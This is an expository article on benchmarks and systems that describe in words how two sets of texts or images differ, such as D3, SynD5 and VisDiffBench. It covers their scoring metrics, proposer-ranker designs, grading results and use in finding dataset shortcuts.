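# Benchmarks that test whether a system can say how two sets of images or texts differ

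## Describing how two sets differ, and testing it with a known answer

A set-difference system takes two collections of images or texts, A and B, and states in words what is more often true of A than of B. Suppose A holds 100 photographs of people riding racing horses and B holds 100 of people riding dressage horses. "Horse racing events" is a good answer because it fits the photographs in A and few if any in B. "People on horses" would be accurate but useless because it fits both sets equally well. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) named this task set difference captioning in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* and built VisDiffBench, a collection of 187 pairs of image sets that includes this example. A year earlier, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had posed the same problem for text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*,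 work that later researchers call D3.

The right answer depends on both sets, because the second set determines which properties of the first are worth mentioning. When photographs of horse racing are compared with photographs of dressage, the answer is something about racing, and swapping the sets makes it something about dressage. When the same racing photographs are compared with photographs of motor racing, the answer is the horses. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that a description of one large set by itself tends to be either trivial ("there are cars") or unmanageably long.

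The answer must also be a statement that someone could check against one item at a time. Without constraints, the language model GPT-3 tended to write answers like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes two claims, the second about a whole group. Zhong and colleagues therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut each answer off at the first comma or full stop.

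### The gap

Once a description is checkable item by item, there is an obvious way to measure how well it separates the sets. For a description h,

gap(h) = (share of A for which h is true) − (share of B for which h is true).

The gap runs from −1 to 1. Suppose, with invented counts, that we have ten photographs from each of the horse sets. If "a jockey in bright silks" is true of nine photographs in A and one in B, its gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. "A grandstand in the background" is true of four in A and one in B, so its gap is 0.3. "A rider on a horse" is true of all twenty and has a gap of 0. "A rider in a tailcoat" is true of none in A and seven in B, so its gap is −0.7, which makes it a poor answer here but a good one if the question is what is more common in B than in A.

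Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this quantity validity, or V, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. Their work, known as D5, is the successor to D3. Three crowdworkers rate how certain they are that the description holds for a given text, and their average rating, between 0 and 1, replaces a yes-or-no judgment. V is the mean of these averages over a sample of A minus the mean over a sample of B.

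Other papers use other scales, so comparing their numbers directly can mislead. The D3 score is the share of random pairs, one text from each set, in which the text from A fits the description better. Papers on several image systems report AUROC, the chance that a random image from A gets a higher matching score than a random image from B. A description that fits both sets equally well scores 0.5 on either scale but has a gap of 0. If a description is either true or false of each item and ties count as half a win, both scores equal (1 + gap)/2, so the jockey's silks would score 0.9. This conversion is no longer exact when the matching score is continuous, as it usually is for images.

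A description with a high gap can still be useless. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know how high-scoring essays differ in writing style from low-scoring ones. The description "achieves higher scores" has a gap of 1 by construction but gives the user no new information, so in D5 evaluators rate relevance to the user's goal separately from validity. Many descriptions also usually have a positive gap. When Dunlap and colleagues compared photographs of dining tables from two datasets, "birthday party" was a valid difference, but "people posing for a picture" separated the sets better.

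### Proposing candidates and ranking them

Measuring the gap of a given description is laborious but straightforward. Finding a description to measure is harder, because any short phrase is a candidate. The direct approach would be to show a model both sets in full and ask how they differ. This was not possible in 2022, when GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for five texts from each set.

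Zhong and colleagues split the job in D3, and nearly every later system has kept the split. The first part, the proposer, sees a few samples from each set and suggests descriptions. In D3 it was GPT-3, which read five texts from each side and completed a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with thirty different selections of texts, two completions each, gave 60 candidates. The second part, the ranker, checks every candidate on many more samples and orders the list. In D3 it was a question-answering model that tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system returned the best five. (The ranker goes by "verifier" in D3 and "validator" in D5.)

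For images, Dunlap and colleagues kept the division between proposer and ranker but used different models for each. Their system, VisDiff, draws 20 images from each set, has one model caption each image, and has GPT-4 propose ten differences from the captions. It does this three times, drawing a new sample each time. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, then ranks the candidates by scoring each one against every image in both sets. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to chest X-rays, using models with medical training and feeding the best candidates back to the proposer for further rounds.

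The ranker can demote a proposed difference that doesn't hold across the full sets, but it can't add one that the proposer missed. If three of the 20 racing photographs happen to show rain, the proposer may suggest "horses in the rain", and a check on the full sets will push that down the list. But suppose 5% of set A shows something that set B never shows. A draw of 20 images from A then has a 64% chance of including at least one such image (1 − 0.95^20), and a draw of five has a 23% chance. Even when one turns up, it is a single picture among 20 with nothing to mark it as important. More rounds give the proposer more chances to notice the difference.

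Models can take much more input than they could in 2022, so the task may no longer need to be split into two stages. Shen and colleagues said in January 2026 that no existing model could reason reliably over two sets of thousands of images. In September 2026 Truetsch and colleagues tested a single-pass approach. They gave a vision-language model 100 images from each set in one prompt and asked it to propose and rank differences. They scored the top description 1 for a match with the known answer and 0.5 for a partial match. On pairs of traffic-related image sets from web search, the single pass averaged 0.64 and a two-stage system 0.73. On sets that CLIP had selected from real driving footage, the averages were 0.49 and 0.64. On much cleaner sets based on human annotations, the averages were close, at 0.53 and 0.56.

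Truetsch and colleagues attribute the advantage to the ranker's access to the complete sets, since the single pass uses only a small sample. That cannot be the full explanation, because the web-search and CLIP-picked sets contain just 100 images each, so the single prompt already included all of them. The model could probably take in 200 images but not keep track of what was common in each set. The two-stage system also benefited from three rounds of proposals. The experiment covered only open-weight models (ones that anybody can download), so it doesn't show how well the strongest commercial models would do in a single pass.

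Two recent systems avoid sampling in a different way, by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another model's internal state as thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a concept a person can name. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of texts by counting how many documents in each set activate each feature, then subtracting. This amounts to computing the gap directly for some 60,000 ready-made descriptions at once. In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) work on images and compare the whole distribution of activations for each feature. They note that this approach can miss a difference that matches no feature in the dictionary, so they add a second method to catch such cases.

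### What auditors would use it for

The choice of sets A and B determines what question the system answers. If A contains the inputs that a model gets wrong and B the ones it gets right, a good description identifies a kind of input the model tends to get wrong. Dunlap and colleagues did this with two image classifiers from the ResNet family, and the top descriptions of the misclassified images included "people interacting with objects". A developer can use that description to decide where to look next, which would not be possible from the error rate alone.

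If B is the data a model was trained on and A is the data it receives in use, the description names a distribution shift, a change in the inputs that may make the model less reliable. Truetsch and colleagues compared pictures of pedestrians in Boston and Singapore, as a company might before moving a fleet of autonomous vehicles from one city to the other. Five of the top eight descriptions involved construction work, so the company might check whether its vehicles recognise construction workers. Some of the eight had AUROC scores of only about 0.54, so differences that matter in practice can be faint.

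A third split divides a model's training data into its two classes. Zhong and colleagues ran D3 on a collection of spam and ordinary text messages, and it reported that the spam had more hyperlinks. A classifier could learn to use links as a shortcut for identifying spam. To check, the researchers tested a classifier that was 99% accurate on the original data with ten of their own work messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links.

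That last step matters because a set-difference system returns a correlation, as Zhong and colleagues warn in D5. Finding out whether the property causes the model's behaviour requires an experiment, such as removing the links.

### Where the right answer comes from

In these applications, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Anyone can still check the descriptions the system returns by measuring their gaps on fresh samples, since a false description will have a gap near zero. But this check doesn't reveal differences the system missed. Suppose a classifier fails on images with people in them and also on images taken at night, and the system reports only the people. The reported description has a substantial gap, and nothing in the output shows that another is missing. To count misses, a tester needs to know beforehand how the sets differ.

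In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) wanted to test a system that compares image generators. Nobody knows in advance how two real generators differ, and finding out by hand across all possible prompts is impractical. So they used the same generator for both sets of images and added a visual attribute, such as flames, to the prompts for one set. This gave them 60 known differences. A judge, either a person or a language model, then decides whether the system's description means the same as the reference description, the short text that counts as correct for that pair.

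Test collections get their reference descriptions in different ways, and this affects what a score means.

VisDiffBench and SynD5, the synthetic half of D5, plant the answer by deliberately building a difference into each pair of sets. A high score means that the system recovered that difference. But the sets can also differ by accident. If a search for racing photographs happens to return pictures taken from further away than a search for dressage, a system that reports this is right but gets no credit.

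For a human-labelled answer, people write down what they think the difference is between two existing sets. The 54 tasks in D3 use such answers, so a high score on them means agreement with those people, who can be mistaken. The same study included a related dataset that many researchers had used to test for subjective versus objective writing. A second reading showed that it actually contrasts quotes from film reviews with plot summaries, which D3's system had correctly described.

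OpenD5, the other half of D5, has no reference answers. Its 675 pairs represent real questions, including some about where a language model makes mistakes and some that its makers could not solve. Evaluators can rate the validity and relevance of a system's findings, but they cannot calculate its accuracy.

| Collection | Year | Contents | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 tasks | 2022 | 54 text classification tasks | Labelled by people |
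| SynD5 | 2023 | 300 pairs of synthetic text collections | Planted |
| OpenD5 | 2023 | 675 pairs of real text collections | None |
| VisDiffBench | 2023 | 187 pairs of image sets | Planted |
| Film genres (Jiang and colleagues) | 2025 | Film descriptions | Labelled by people |
| Changed tones (Jiang and colleagues) | 2025 | One model's answers in different tones | Planted |
| Noisy-Diff (Flora and colleagues) | 2026 | Image sets in which few images show the difference | Planted, by selecting on object labels |

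All of these compare sets. VDiff-Bench, introduced in *VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), has a name very close to VisDiffBench, but it asks 1,756 multiple-choice questions about what changed between two single images. Skill at that task does not carry over directly to comparing sets, because two sets of 1,000 images make a million such pairs, and someone would still have to work out what is true of the sets from a million separate descriptions.

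## D3: 54 text classification tasks with human-written answers

The D3 test reuses 54 binary classification tasks, in which people had already given each text a yes-or-no label, such as whether a tweet contains irony. For each task, Zhong and colleagues treated the texts with the positive label as set A and those with the negative label as set B, and had their system state how A differs from B. For the tweets, the reference description is "contains irony", and the system's answer "is sarcastic in tone" counted as a match.

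The tasks and answers come from an earlier project with a different aim. In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) wanted models to classify texts given only a question, such as "Is the tweet an offensive tweet?" Three of the authors, all computer science students, wrote one to three questions for each label, and at least one other author proofread each question. D3 uses the tasks that the earlier project had set aside for evaluation, with the questions turned into statements. Each task has 2.2 statements on average, and a system only has to match one of them.

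The 54 tasks are less varied than a reader might expect, because they come from about ten sources. A dataset with several labels yields several tasks. One collection of tweets supplies separate tasks for posts that support and oppose abortion, feminism and Hillary Clinton. A collection of crisis reports supplies tasks on the need for water, food, shelter and evacuation. Most of the differences between A and B are large. If the labels are correct, the reference description is true of nearly every text in A and almost none in B, so its gap is close to 1.

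### Training the proposer and the ranker

Each prompt to GPT-3, the proposer, held only five texts from each side. Some texts in A may not show the difference, and a prompt full of these would mislead the proposer. The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier to tell A from B and drew ten of the thirty selections from each of three pools: the 5% of texts that it classified most confidently, the top 20%, and all the texts. Selecting texts this way probably also steers the proposer towards whatever surface feature the classifier relied on, which would help anyone looking for shortcuts.

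GPT-3 had no training in describing differences, and no suitable training data existed, so the researchers made some. They and GPT-3 came up with 302 descriptions, ranging from "loves school" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description, and three crowdworkers checked every text. Each description ended up with at least five texts that fit it and five that didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to produce each description from its texts.

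The ranker was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same material. It reads one text from each set and answers a question like "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It then answers again with the two texts in the opposite order. A description earns 1 point if the answers are "yes" and then "no", half a point if both answers are the same, and nothing if they are "no" and then "yes". The description's score is the average over the 400 random pairs.

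### Classification accuracy

This average estimates the D3 score, which the paper calls classification accuracy (CA). CA is the share of random pairs in which the majority of a few crowdworkers consider the text from A the better fit. The main difference from the gap is that CA compares two texts, while the gap needs a yes or no for each text alone. Suppose that every message in A has three exclamation marks and every message in B has two. "Contains exclamation marks" is true of every message, so its gap is 0, but "has more exclamation marks" has a CA of 1. CA can therefore pick up differences of degree, such as longer sentences or a more formal tone, that the gap misses unless someone sets a threshold.

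The drawback is that a moderate CA is ambiguous. If a property is true of 20% of A and none of B, and ties count as half, CA is 0.6. A slight difference in tone throughout A could produce the same number.

Human judgments would be the proper way to measure CA, but they are expensive. In a talk about the paper, Zhong and colleagues put the cost of checking one description on 100 pairs at about $10. Checking 60 candidates for each of the 54 tasks would have cost about $32,000 for a single version of the system, so a model ranks the candidates instead. This ranker is an imperfect substitute. When the researchers gave it the reference descriptions, its average score across the 54 tasks was well below 1. They attribute this to the ranker, and larger rankers did better, but some of the shortfall may come from references that describe the sets badly.

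### Grading the answers

The authors graded the output by hand. They compared five versions of the system, each with five descriptions for each of 54 tasks, which makes 1,350 descriptions, and they did not know which version had produced which. This protects against favouring one version, though not against being generous to all of them. The grades run from A to D (the letters have nothing to do with sets A and B):

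- A: mostly the same meaning as a reference, as with "is related to sports" and "is about sports".
- B: close but different, as with "is about sports team" and "is about sports".
- C: a different meaning that tends to go with the reference, as with "people needs shelter" and "there is an earthquake".
- D: unrelated.

Each task then counts once, with the best grade among the five descriptions.

| Version | A | B | C | D | A or B | A only |
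|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large proposer, fine-tuned, with ranker | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% | 57% |
| Small proposer, fine-tuned, with ranker | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% | 41% |
| Small proposer, not fine-tuned, with ranker | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% | 20% |
| Small proposer, not fine-tuned, no ranker | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% | 7% |
| Recites the 302 training descriptions, with ranker | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% | 9% |

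The large proposer is the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, and the small one has 13 billion. The D3 paper's abstract reports three shares of tasks with an A or a B: (31 + 10)/54 = 76%, (22 + 11)/54 = 61% and 4/54 = 7%. With the small model, adding the ranker raised the share from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 61%. Zhong and colleagues did not test the large model without fine-tuning, or either fine-tuned model without the ranker, so the table can't show how much the ranker still contributed once the proposer was good.

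Counting B grades as successes adds 10 tasks for the best version and 11 for the next. Some of these are easy to accept, such as "is about science" where the reference was "is about math or science". Others are much harder. "Is about learning something new" received a B on a task that separates textbook sentences with a definition from those without one, though readers would be unlikely to guess that difference from the answer. With A grades alone, the best version succeeded on 57% of tasks and the small fine-tuned one on 41%.

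The version in the last row was a control that could only choose from the 302 descriptions in the training data. It shows that the fine-tuned proposers weren't simply repeating what they had learned. It also shows that a C is easy to get. The control produced a description at least correlated with the reference in 31 of 54 tasks, even though its descriptions were written without knowledge of these tasks.

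Taking the best of five also helps a lot. An appendix gives the grades for the top-ranked description alone, and there the best version has 13 As and 19 Bs, or 59% of tasks instead of 76%. With A grades only, it drops to 24%. The small fine-tuned version has 14 As, one more than the large one, so on this strictest count the larger model had no advantage at all. (It still led on A and B together, by 32 tasks to 24.)

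For the best version, looking at the second description as well as the first doubles the number of As, from 13 to 26. The ranker had often put a near miss above the exact answer. This isn't surprising, because two descriptions that mean almost the same thing have almost the same CA, and an estimate from 400 pairs can easily be off by a couple of percentage points. A user who read only the first description would have got the exact answer about a quarter of the time.

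GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models are far more capable, so the 76% score doesn't indicate how well a system built today would do. A new run would also be hard to interpret, because the datasets are public and popular, and the 2021 paper includes the full list of questions behind the reference descriptions. A recent model might recognise a dataset from a few examples and recall what its label is supposed to mean, instead of working out the difference from the two sets.

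### Why the automatic score did not help

Grading 1,350 descriptions by hand is slow, so Zhong and colleagues first tried an automatic score. They used *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore matches each word in one sentence to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. For each task, the researchers took the highest BERTScore between any of the five descriptions and any of the references.

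The average BERTScores were 0.930 for the best version, 0.927 for the small fine-tuned one, 0.907 without fine-tuning and 0.899 with neither fine-tuning nor ranker. When scored by hand, the first and last differed by a factor of ten. BERTScore put the four in the right order but barely separated the top two. The large model beat the small one by more than half a point (0.005) on 46% of tasks and lost by as much on 31%.

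One reason is that even unrelated sentences get high BERTScores. Zhang and colleagues observed that the scores fall in a narrow range, possibly because of how language models arrange their vectors. They suggest measuring the average score b of random, unrelated sentence pairs and reporting (score − b)/(1 − b) instead. In an example from PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the download page for the software, this turns 0.959 into 0.759, which implies that b is about 0.83 for the default English model. If Zhong and colleagues used that model (they don't say), their range of 0.899 to 0.930 would become roughly 0.40 to 0.59. The rescaled scores are easier to read, but rescaling can't change which version scores higher. Taking the maximum also makes weak systems look better, because five descriptions and about two references make about eleven pairs, any of which could be similar by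 chance.

BERTScore has another problem that rescaling would not fix. The version that recites training descriptions scored 0.916, above the 0.907 of the small model without fine-tuning, even though the reciting version has fewer As and fewer As and Bs combined. It does have fewer Ds, and BERTScore ranks all five versions in the same order as the number of answers graded anything but D. Five versions are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if BERTScore can detect whether two phrases are related but is poor at detecting whether they mean the same thing.

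### The subjectivity dataset

Everything so far assumes that the references are right, which is doubtful for at least one dataset. SUBJ, the dataset of film-review quotes and plot summaries, supplies two of the 54 tasks, one for each class. The references are "contains subjective opinions" for one class and "is a more objective description of what happened" for the other. The best version of D3's system answered "is a review of a movie" and "is a plot summary of a film", and both answers received a D.

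The system's answers are closer to how the data was collected. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) wanted to classify film reviews as positive or negative after removing plot description, because a sentence like "The protagonist tries to protect her good name" contains the word "good" but no praise. To train a filter, they needed sentences of opinion and sentences of plot description, but collections of these were hard to find. So they took 5,000 snippets from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes as the subjective class, and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on the Internet Movie Database as what they called "(mostly) objective" data.

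This shortcut was sensible for Pang and Lee, who needed to separate opinion from plot. The data were less suited to testing subjectivity in general, but Zhong and colleagues had themselves used them that way in 2021, with the question "Is the text subjective?"

There is some truth in the reference. One of the snippets, "Smart and alert, thirteen conversations about one thing is a small gem", is certainly an opinion. Both descriptions probably separate the two sets well, and if so, neither CA nor the gap can show which is better. Only texts from outside the dataset could show that, such as a furious hotel review (subjective, but not about a film) or a dry news report (objective, but not a plot summary). A label records what the makers of a dataset meant to collect, but the sets can also differ in other ways, such as source, topic and style.

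The two Ds are also hard to justify on the paper's own scale. A C is meant for correlated descriptions, and being a film review is clearly correlated with containing opinions. If both answers counted as correct, the best version would have succeeded on 43 of 54 tasks, or 80%. A third D may be a similar case. One task separates questions that ask for factual information from other posts on a community forum, where the sample posts are about life in Qatar. The system answered that the factual ones were "immigration related questions". It is quite possible that questions about immigration are more common among the factual ones, but the D only means that the answer doesn't match the label. The system also made clear mistakes. For questions that ask about an entity, its best answer was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

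### Findings without an answer key

Zhong and colleagues also ran the system on sets without reference descriptions. In one experiment, they used ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences produced by an algorithm. One of the authors read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five. This time crowdworkers supplied the judgments for CA, and the system averaged 0.80 against the author's 0.77. The comparison somewhat favours the system, which had five attempts and a person to choose among them. Unlike agreement with a label, though, it measures how well a description fits the sets.

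The more useful findings were shortcuts, like the links in spam. MNLI is a dataset in which a model decides whether a premise makes a second sentence true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither. The 2021 project left it out of the 54 tasks as too complicated to test on. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that they often produced contradictions by adding a negation. A simple classifier that never saw the premise was right about 53% of the time, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common class.

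D3's system received only the second sentences, with those from contradictions on one side and those from entailments on the other. It returned "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". This difference is much fainter than those in the 54 tasks. The five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradictions each appear in between 0.1% and 7.6% of them. Together they cover at most 18% of the contradictions, so a description that listed just those words would have a gap of at most 0.18. "Contains a negative statement" is broader and may do better. Negation is rare among the entailments too. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples are entailments with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which is around 2% of the entailments if these make up a third of the data.

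So the system could find a difference that most of the texts don't show. But this shortcut had been published four years earlier, and the researchers knew which of the system's descriptions to take seriously, while someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset would have to decide that without help.

The spam hyperlinks are the better example because the researchers also tested whether a classifier depended on them. The proposer was mostly responsible for identifying the hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues say their ranker was worse at checking whether a text contains a link than a simple rule would be, so it could have ranked the right description lower.

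The 54 tasks also include a collection of spam text messages. The reference answer is "is a spam", and the best version received an A for 'is a "spam" SMS'. The dataset's owner would learn nothing new from that answer. The answer "has a higher number of hyperlinks" would reveal a fault in any classifier trained on the dataset, but it would have received a C at best. The D3 tasks cannot record which answer a user wanted, and Zhong and colleagues made the user's goal part of the problem in D5.

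## SynD5: synthetic corpora with one relevant and one distracting difference

Zhong and colleagues built SynD5 to test whether systems use the goal that D5 adds to each problem. Each of SynD5's 300 problems contains two planted differences. One answers the user's question, and the other is a distractor that is easier to spot but irrelevant to the question. A system gets no credit for reporting the distractor.

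### Making the problems

The texts vary in three properties, which the body of the paper calls topic, genre and language. The appendix instead lists "topic, genre, and style", but it gives rap lyrics and screenplays as examples of style, and French and Spanish as examples of language, so style and genre are almost certainly the same property.

The researchers drew up 14 topics, 9 genres and 7 languages. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude then wrote 54,000 texts, each to a random combination, such as a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. There are 14 × 9 × 7 = 882 combinations, so each has about 61 texts on average. Building a problem from this stock takes four steps:

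1. Pick one property at random as the target, which the user will ask about, and another as the distractor.
2. Pick two values for each property, one for set A and one for set B.
3. Draw ten texts for each set, all of which have that set's distractor value.
4. Give only a share of the texts their set's target value. The share is 60%, 80% or 100%, with equal probability.

(The paper calls this share V, the same letter it uses for the gap, but they are different quantities.)

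The appendix also mentions giving the system up to two example descriptions for each problem, drawn from other values of the target property. These would show how detailed an answer should be, but according to a later appendix, the researchers left them out of the experiments below.

### Why the larger gap is the wrong answer

Suppose the target difference is topic and the distractor is language. Set A has ten English texts, eight of them (80%) about sports, and set B has ten French texts, eight of them about art. The user wants to know how the sets differ in topic.

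"Is in English" is true of every text in A and none in B, so its gap is 1. "Is about sports" is true of eight of the ten texts in A. Its gap depends on the other two texts in each set, whose topics the paper doesn't specify. If they are about neither sports nor art, the gap is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If they have the other set's topic, two texts in B are about sports and the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| Share with the target value | Gap of "is about sports", leftovers on other topics | Gap of "is about sports", leftovers on the other set's topic | Gap of "is in English" |
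|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

"Is in English" therefore always separates the sets at least as well as the reference description, and in two thirds of problems it separates them better. It is still the wrong answer, because the user asked about topic. Methods that look only for what separates the sets make this mistake. Zhong and colleagues tried naive Bayes, which finds the words most typical of each set, on an English set and a German set that also differed in topic. It picked out words like the English "the" and the German "die".

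The same thing can happen in real research. Xu, Liu and Ai warn in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) that language models asked to explain a difference choose whatever separates the groups best overall, which may be a confound. They propose that the researcher name the confounding property and look for differences that hold within subgroups. Here that would mean comparing English texts with English texts, but set B in SynD5 has none, so a system can get the right answer only by using the goal.

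### What the goal and the ranker contribute

Zhong and colleagues varied the model that proposed candidates, whether it saw the goal, and whether a ranker chose among the candidates. The proposing models were GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, an older model from the GPT-3 family. Without the goal, the prompt said only that the user wanted to understand how the two sets differed. The ranker was Flan-T5, a smaller language model fine-tuned on human ratings. It estimated each candidate's gap, and the system returned the candidate with the largest estimate. Without the ranker, the system returned a random candidate. Claude v1.3 then judged whether the returned description was equivalent to the reference.

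The researchers later ran two further proposers, GPT-3.5-turbo and an off-the-shelf Flan-T5:

| Proposer | Goal and ranker | Ranker, no goal | Goal, no ranker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 27% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Flan-T5 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The goal and the ranker help much more together than separately. For GPT-4, adding the goal raises the score by 3 points without the ranker and by 12 points with it. This makes sense because the ranker isn't given the goal and orders candidates by their gap alone. If "is in English" is among the candidates, an accurate ranker will put it first. The proposer therefore has to keep the distractor off the list, and without the goal it can do that only by chance.

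Without the goal, a system that always found the description with the largest gap would report the distractor whenever the share is 60% or 80%. When the share is 100%, the two descriptions tie, so it would be right half the time, which works out to about 17% of all problems. GPT-4's 15% is close to this figure, but probably by coincidence, judging by the more lenient scores below.

The results don't include how often a correct description appeared anywhere in the list of candidates, so it's hard to say why the best system failed on 73% of problems. The proposer may never have written the right answer, or the ranker may not have selected it. GPT-3.5-turbo's tie with GPT-4 is weak evidence that the proposer wasn't the only limit, although the two could also have tied because the judge rejected good answers from both.

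### How strict the judge is

Claude v1.3 compared each description with the reference and answered "yes", "related" or "no". Its prompt contained six worked examples. "German" and "Deutsch" was a "yes", and "Korean" and "Japanese" was a "no". A description that named sports as the topic was "related" to a reference about a sports team recruiting new members. Only a "yes" counts towards the scores above.

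The actual topics in SynD5 are narrow; the paper mentions "sports team recruiting athletes" and "celebrity love stories", among others. The answer "is sports-related", which the paper uses to explain the benchmark, would therefore probably be too broad to pass the benchmark's own test. A system has to find the right property and state it at the level of detail the researchers had in mind.

As a check, the researchers also counted "related" answers as correct. In a separate check, they kept the strict standard but used text-davinci-003 as the judge.

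| Proposer and standard | Goal and ranker | Ranker, no goal | Goal, no ranker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, equivalent only | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4, equivalent only, other judge | 23% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4, similar also counts | 53% | 43% | 24% | 24% |
| text-davinci-003, equivalent only | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| text-davinci-003, equivalent only, other judge | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
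| text-davinci-003, similar also counts | 46% | 23% | 24% | 16% |

Changing the judge lowers the best system's score by 4 points, while relaxing the standard nearly doubles it. GPT-4 scores more than twice as high as text-davinci-003 on the strict standard, but leads by only 53% to 46% on the lenient one. About half of GPT-4's acceptable answers were exact, compared with about a quarter of text-davinci-003's. So GPT-4's advantage came mostly from stating the difference precisely rather than from noticing roughly what it was.

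Zhong and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under both checks. They mostly do, but GPT-4 without the ranker scored 24% on the lenient standard whether or not it had the goal.

GPT-4's score of 43% with the ranker but no goal is also odd. A perfect separator that ignored the goal would get only about 17%, because a description of the language isn't related to a description of the topic. Perhaps GPT-4 tends to describe what texts are about even without a goal, and doesn't always mention that one set is in French. It may also have mentioned both differences in one description, which the judge could have called "related", or the ranker may have misjudged some candidates. Whatever the reason, the distractor was less misleading in practice than the gaps suggest.

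### New York Times articles

To check that the results weren't specific to generated text, the researchers built a second version from New York Times articles. The articles came from a collection used in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023), in which each article has one of 9 topics, such as politics or arts, and one of 10 locations, such as France or Italy. Topic and location replaced topic, genre and language, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

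On the strict standard, GPT-4 scored 55% and GPT-3.5-turbo 61% with the goal and the ranker. The researchers did not find a significant difference between the two. Without the goal, the scores fell to 28% and 24%, and without the ranker, both were 22%. The goal and the ranker therefore improve scores here too, but the best scores are about twice those on generated text.

People's writing is probably not easier to compare in itself, and several other things changed along with the source of the text. For example, the new version leaves out genre. Wang and colleagues made their own synthetic collection that varied in topic, language and writing style, and asked a system to sort the texts by one property at a time. The system's score, which combines how complete and how accurate the groups are, was 98 for topic and 97 for language but 31 for style, barely above the 27 for random sorting. A stronger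 pair of models raised the style score to 45.

Genre can't explain the whole difference, though. It should be the target in about a third of SynD5's problems, so even if GPT-4 got all of those wrong, removing them would only raise its score from 27% to about 40%.

The labels probably explain much of the rest. "Politics" and "France" are the obvious labels, so an answer that finds the right property is likely to match exactly. GPT-4's 55% on the articles supports this, as it is very close to its 53% on SynD5 when similar answers count. The distractor is also weaker, since a difference in location is less obvious than a difference in language. The models may also have seen the articles before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for GPT-3.5-turbo, but argue that describing groups of articles would still have been a new task for it. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

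### What the design can diagnose

SynD5 is good for comparing versions of one system. Scoring needs no human graders, so the researchers could run eight versions on 300 problems each and see what each part contributed. The program also picks the values at random, so a system can't guess the answer from general knowledge. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *HypoBench* that planted answers can be guessed this way, using invented data on college admissions. In the easiest versions of the task, models recovered more than half of the planted rules without seeing any data, presumably because a rule like "students with an A in maths get in" is what one would expect.

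The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues concede that SynD5 "might not reflect user utility in real applications", so they also collected the real pairs in OpenD5. They say they had no budget to test how much the results depend on prompt wording.

The goals in SynD5 are also unusually easy to follow, because each one names the property to describe and there are only three properties. A doctor comparing the side effects of two drugs, by contrast, needs a system that can work out which of many differences count as side effects.

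SynD5 also doesn't test whether a system can find a difference in a large collection, because each set has only ten texts. The proposer's prompt could hold 3,200 tokens and each text was cut to at most 256, so around a dozen of the 20 texts would fit even if all of them were long. Every planted difference appears in at least six of the ten texts, whereas some later image benchmarks make it much rarer.

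Language models seem to do better with small sets. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 80% of the doctors male in one set of stories and 50% in the other. GPT-4o detected the difference in pronouns with ten stories per set, but it could not process 50 full stories per set. When the researchers cut each story to its first two sentences, GPT-4o succeeded with 50 and 100 stories per set and failed with 150 and 200. A simple word-counting method succeeded at every size.

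### Tests with newer models

There appear to be no published SynD5 scores for models from 2025 or 2026, perhaps partly because the benchmark is hard to obtain. The code page by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues offers the OpenD5 problems for download but doesn't mention SynD5. The 27% is therefore a result for 2023 models, and current ones would very likely do better. Newer studies have planted differences in their own data instead, and their results give some idea of what has changed.

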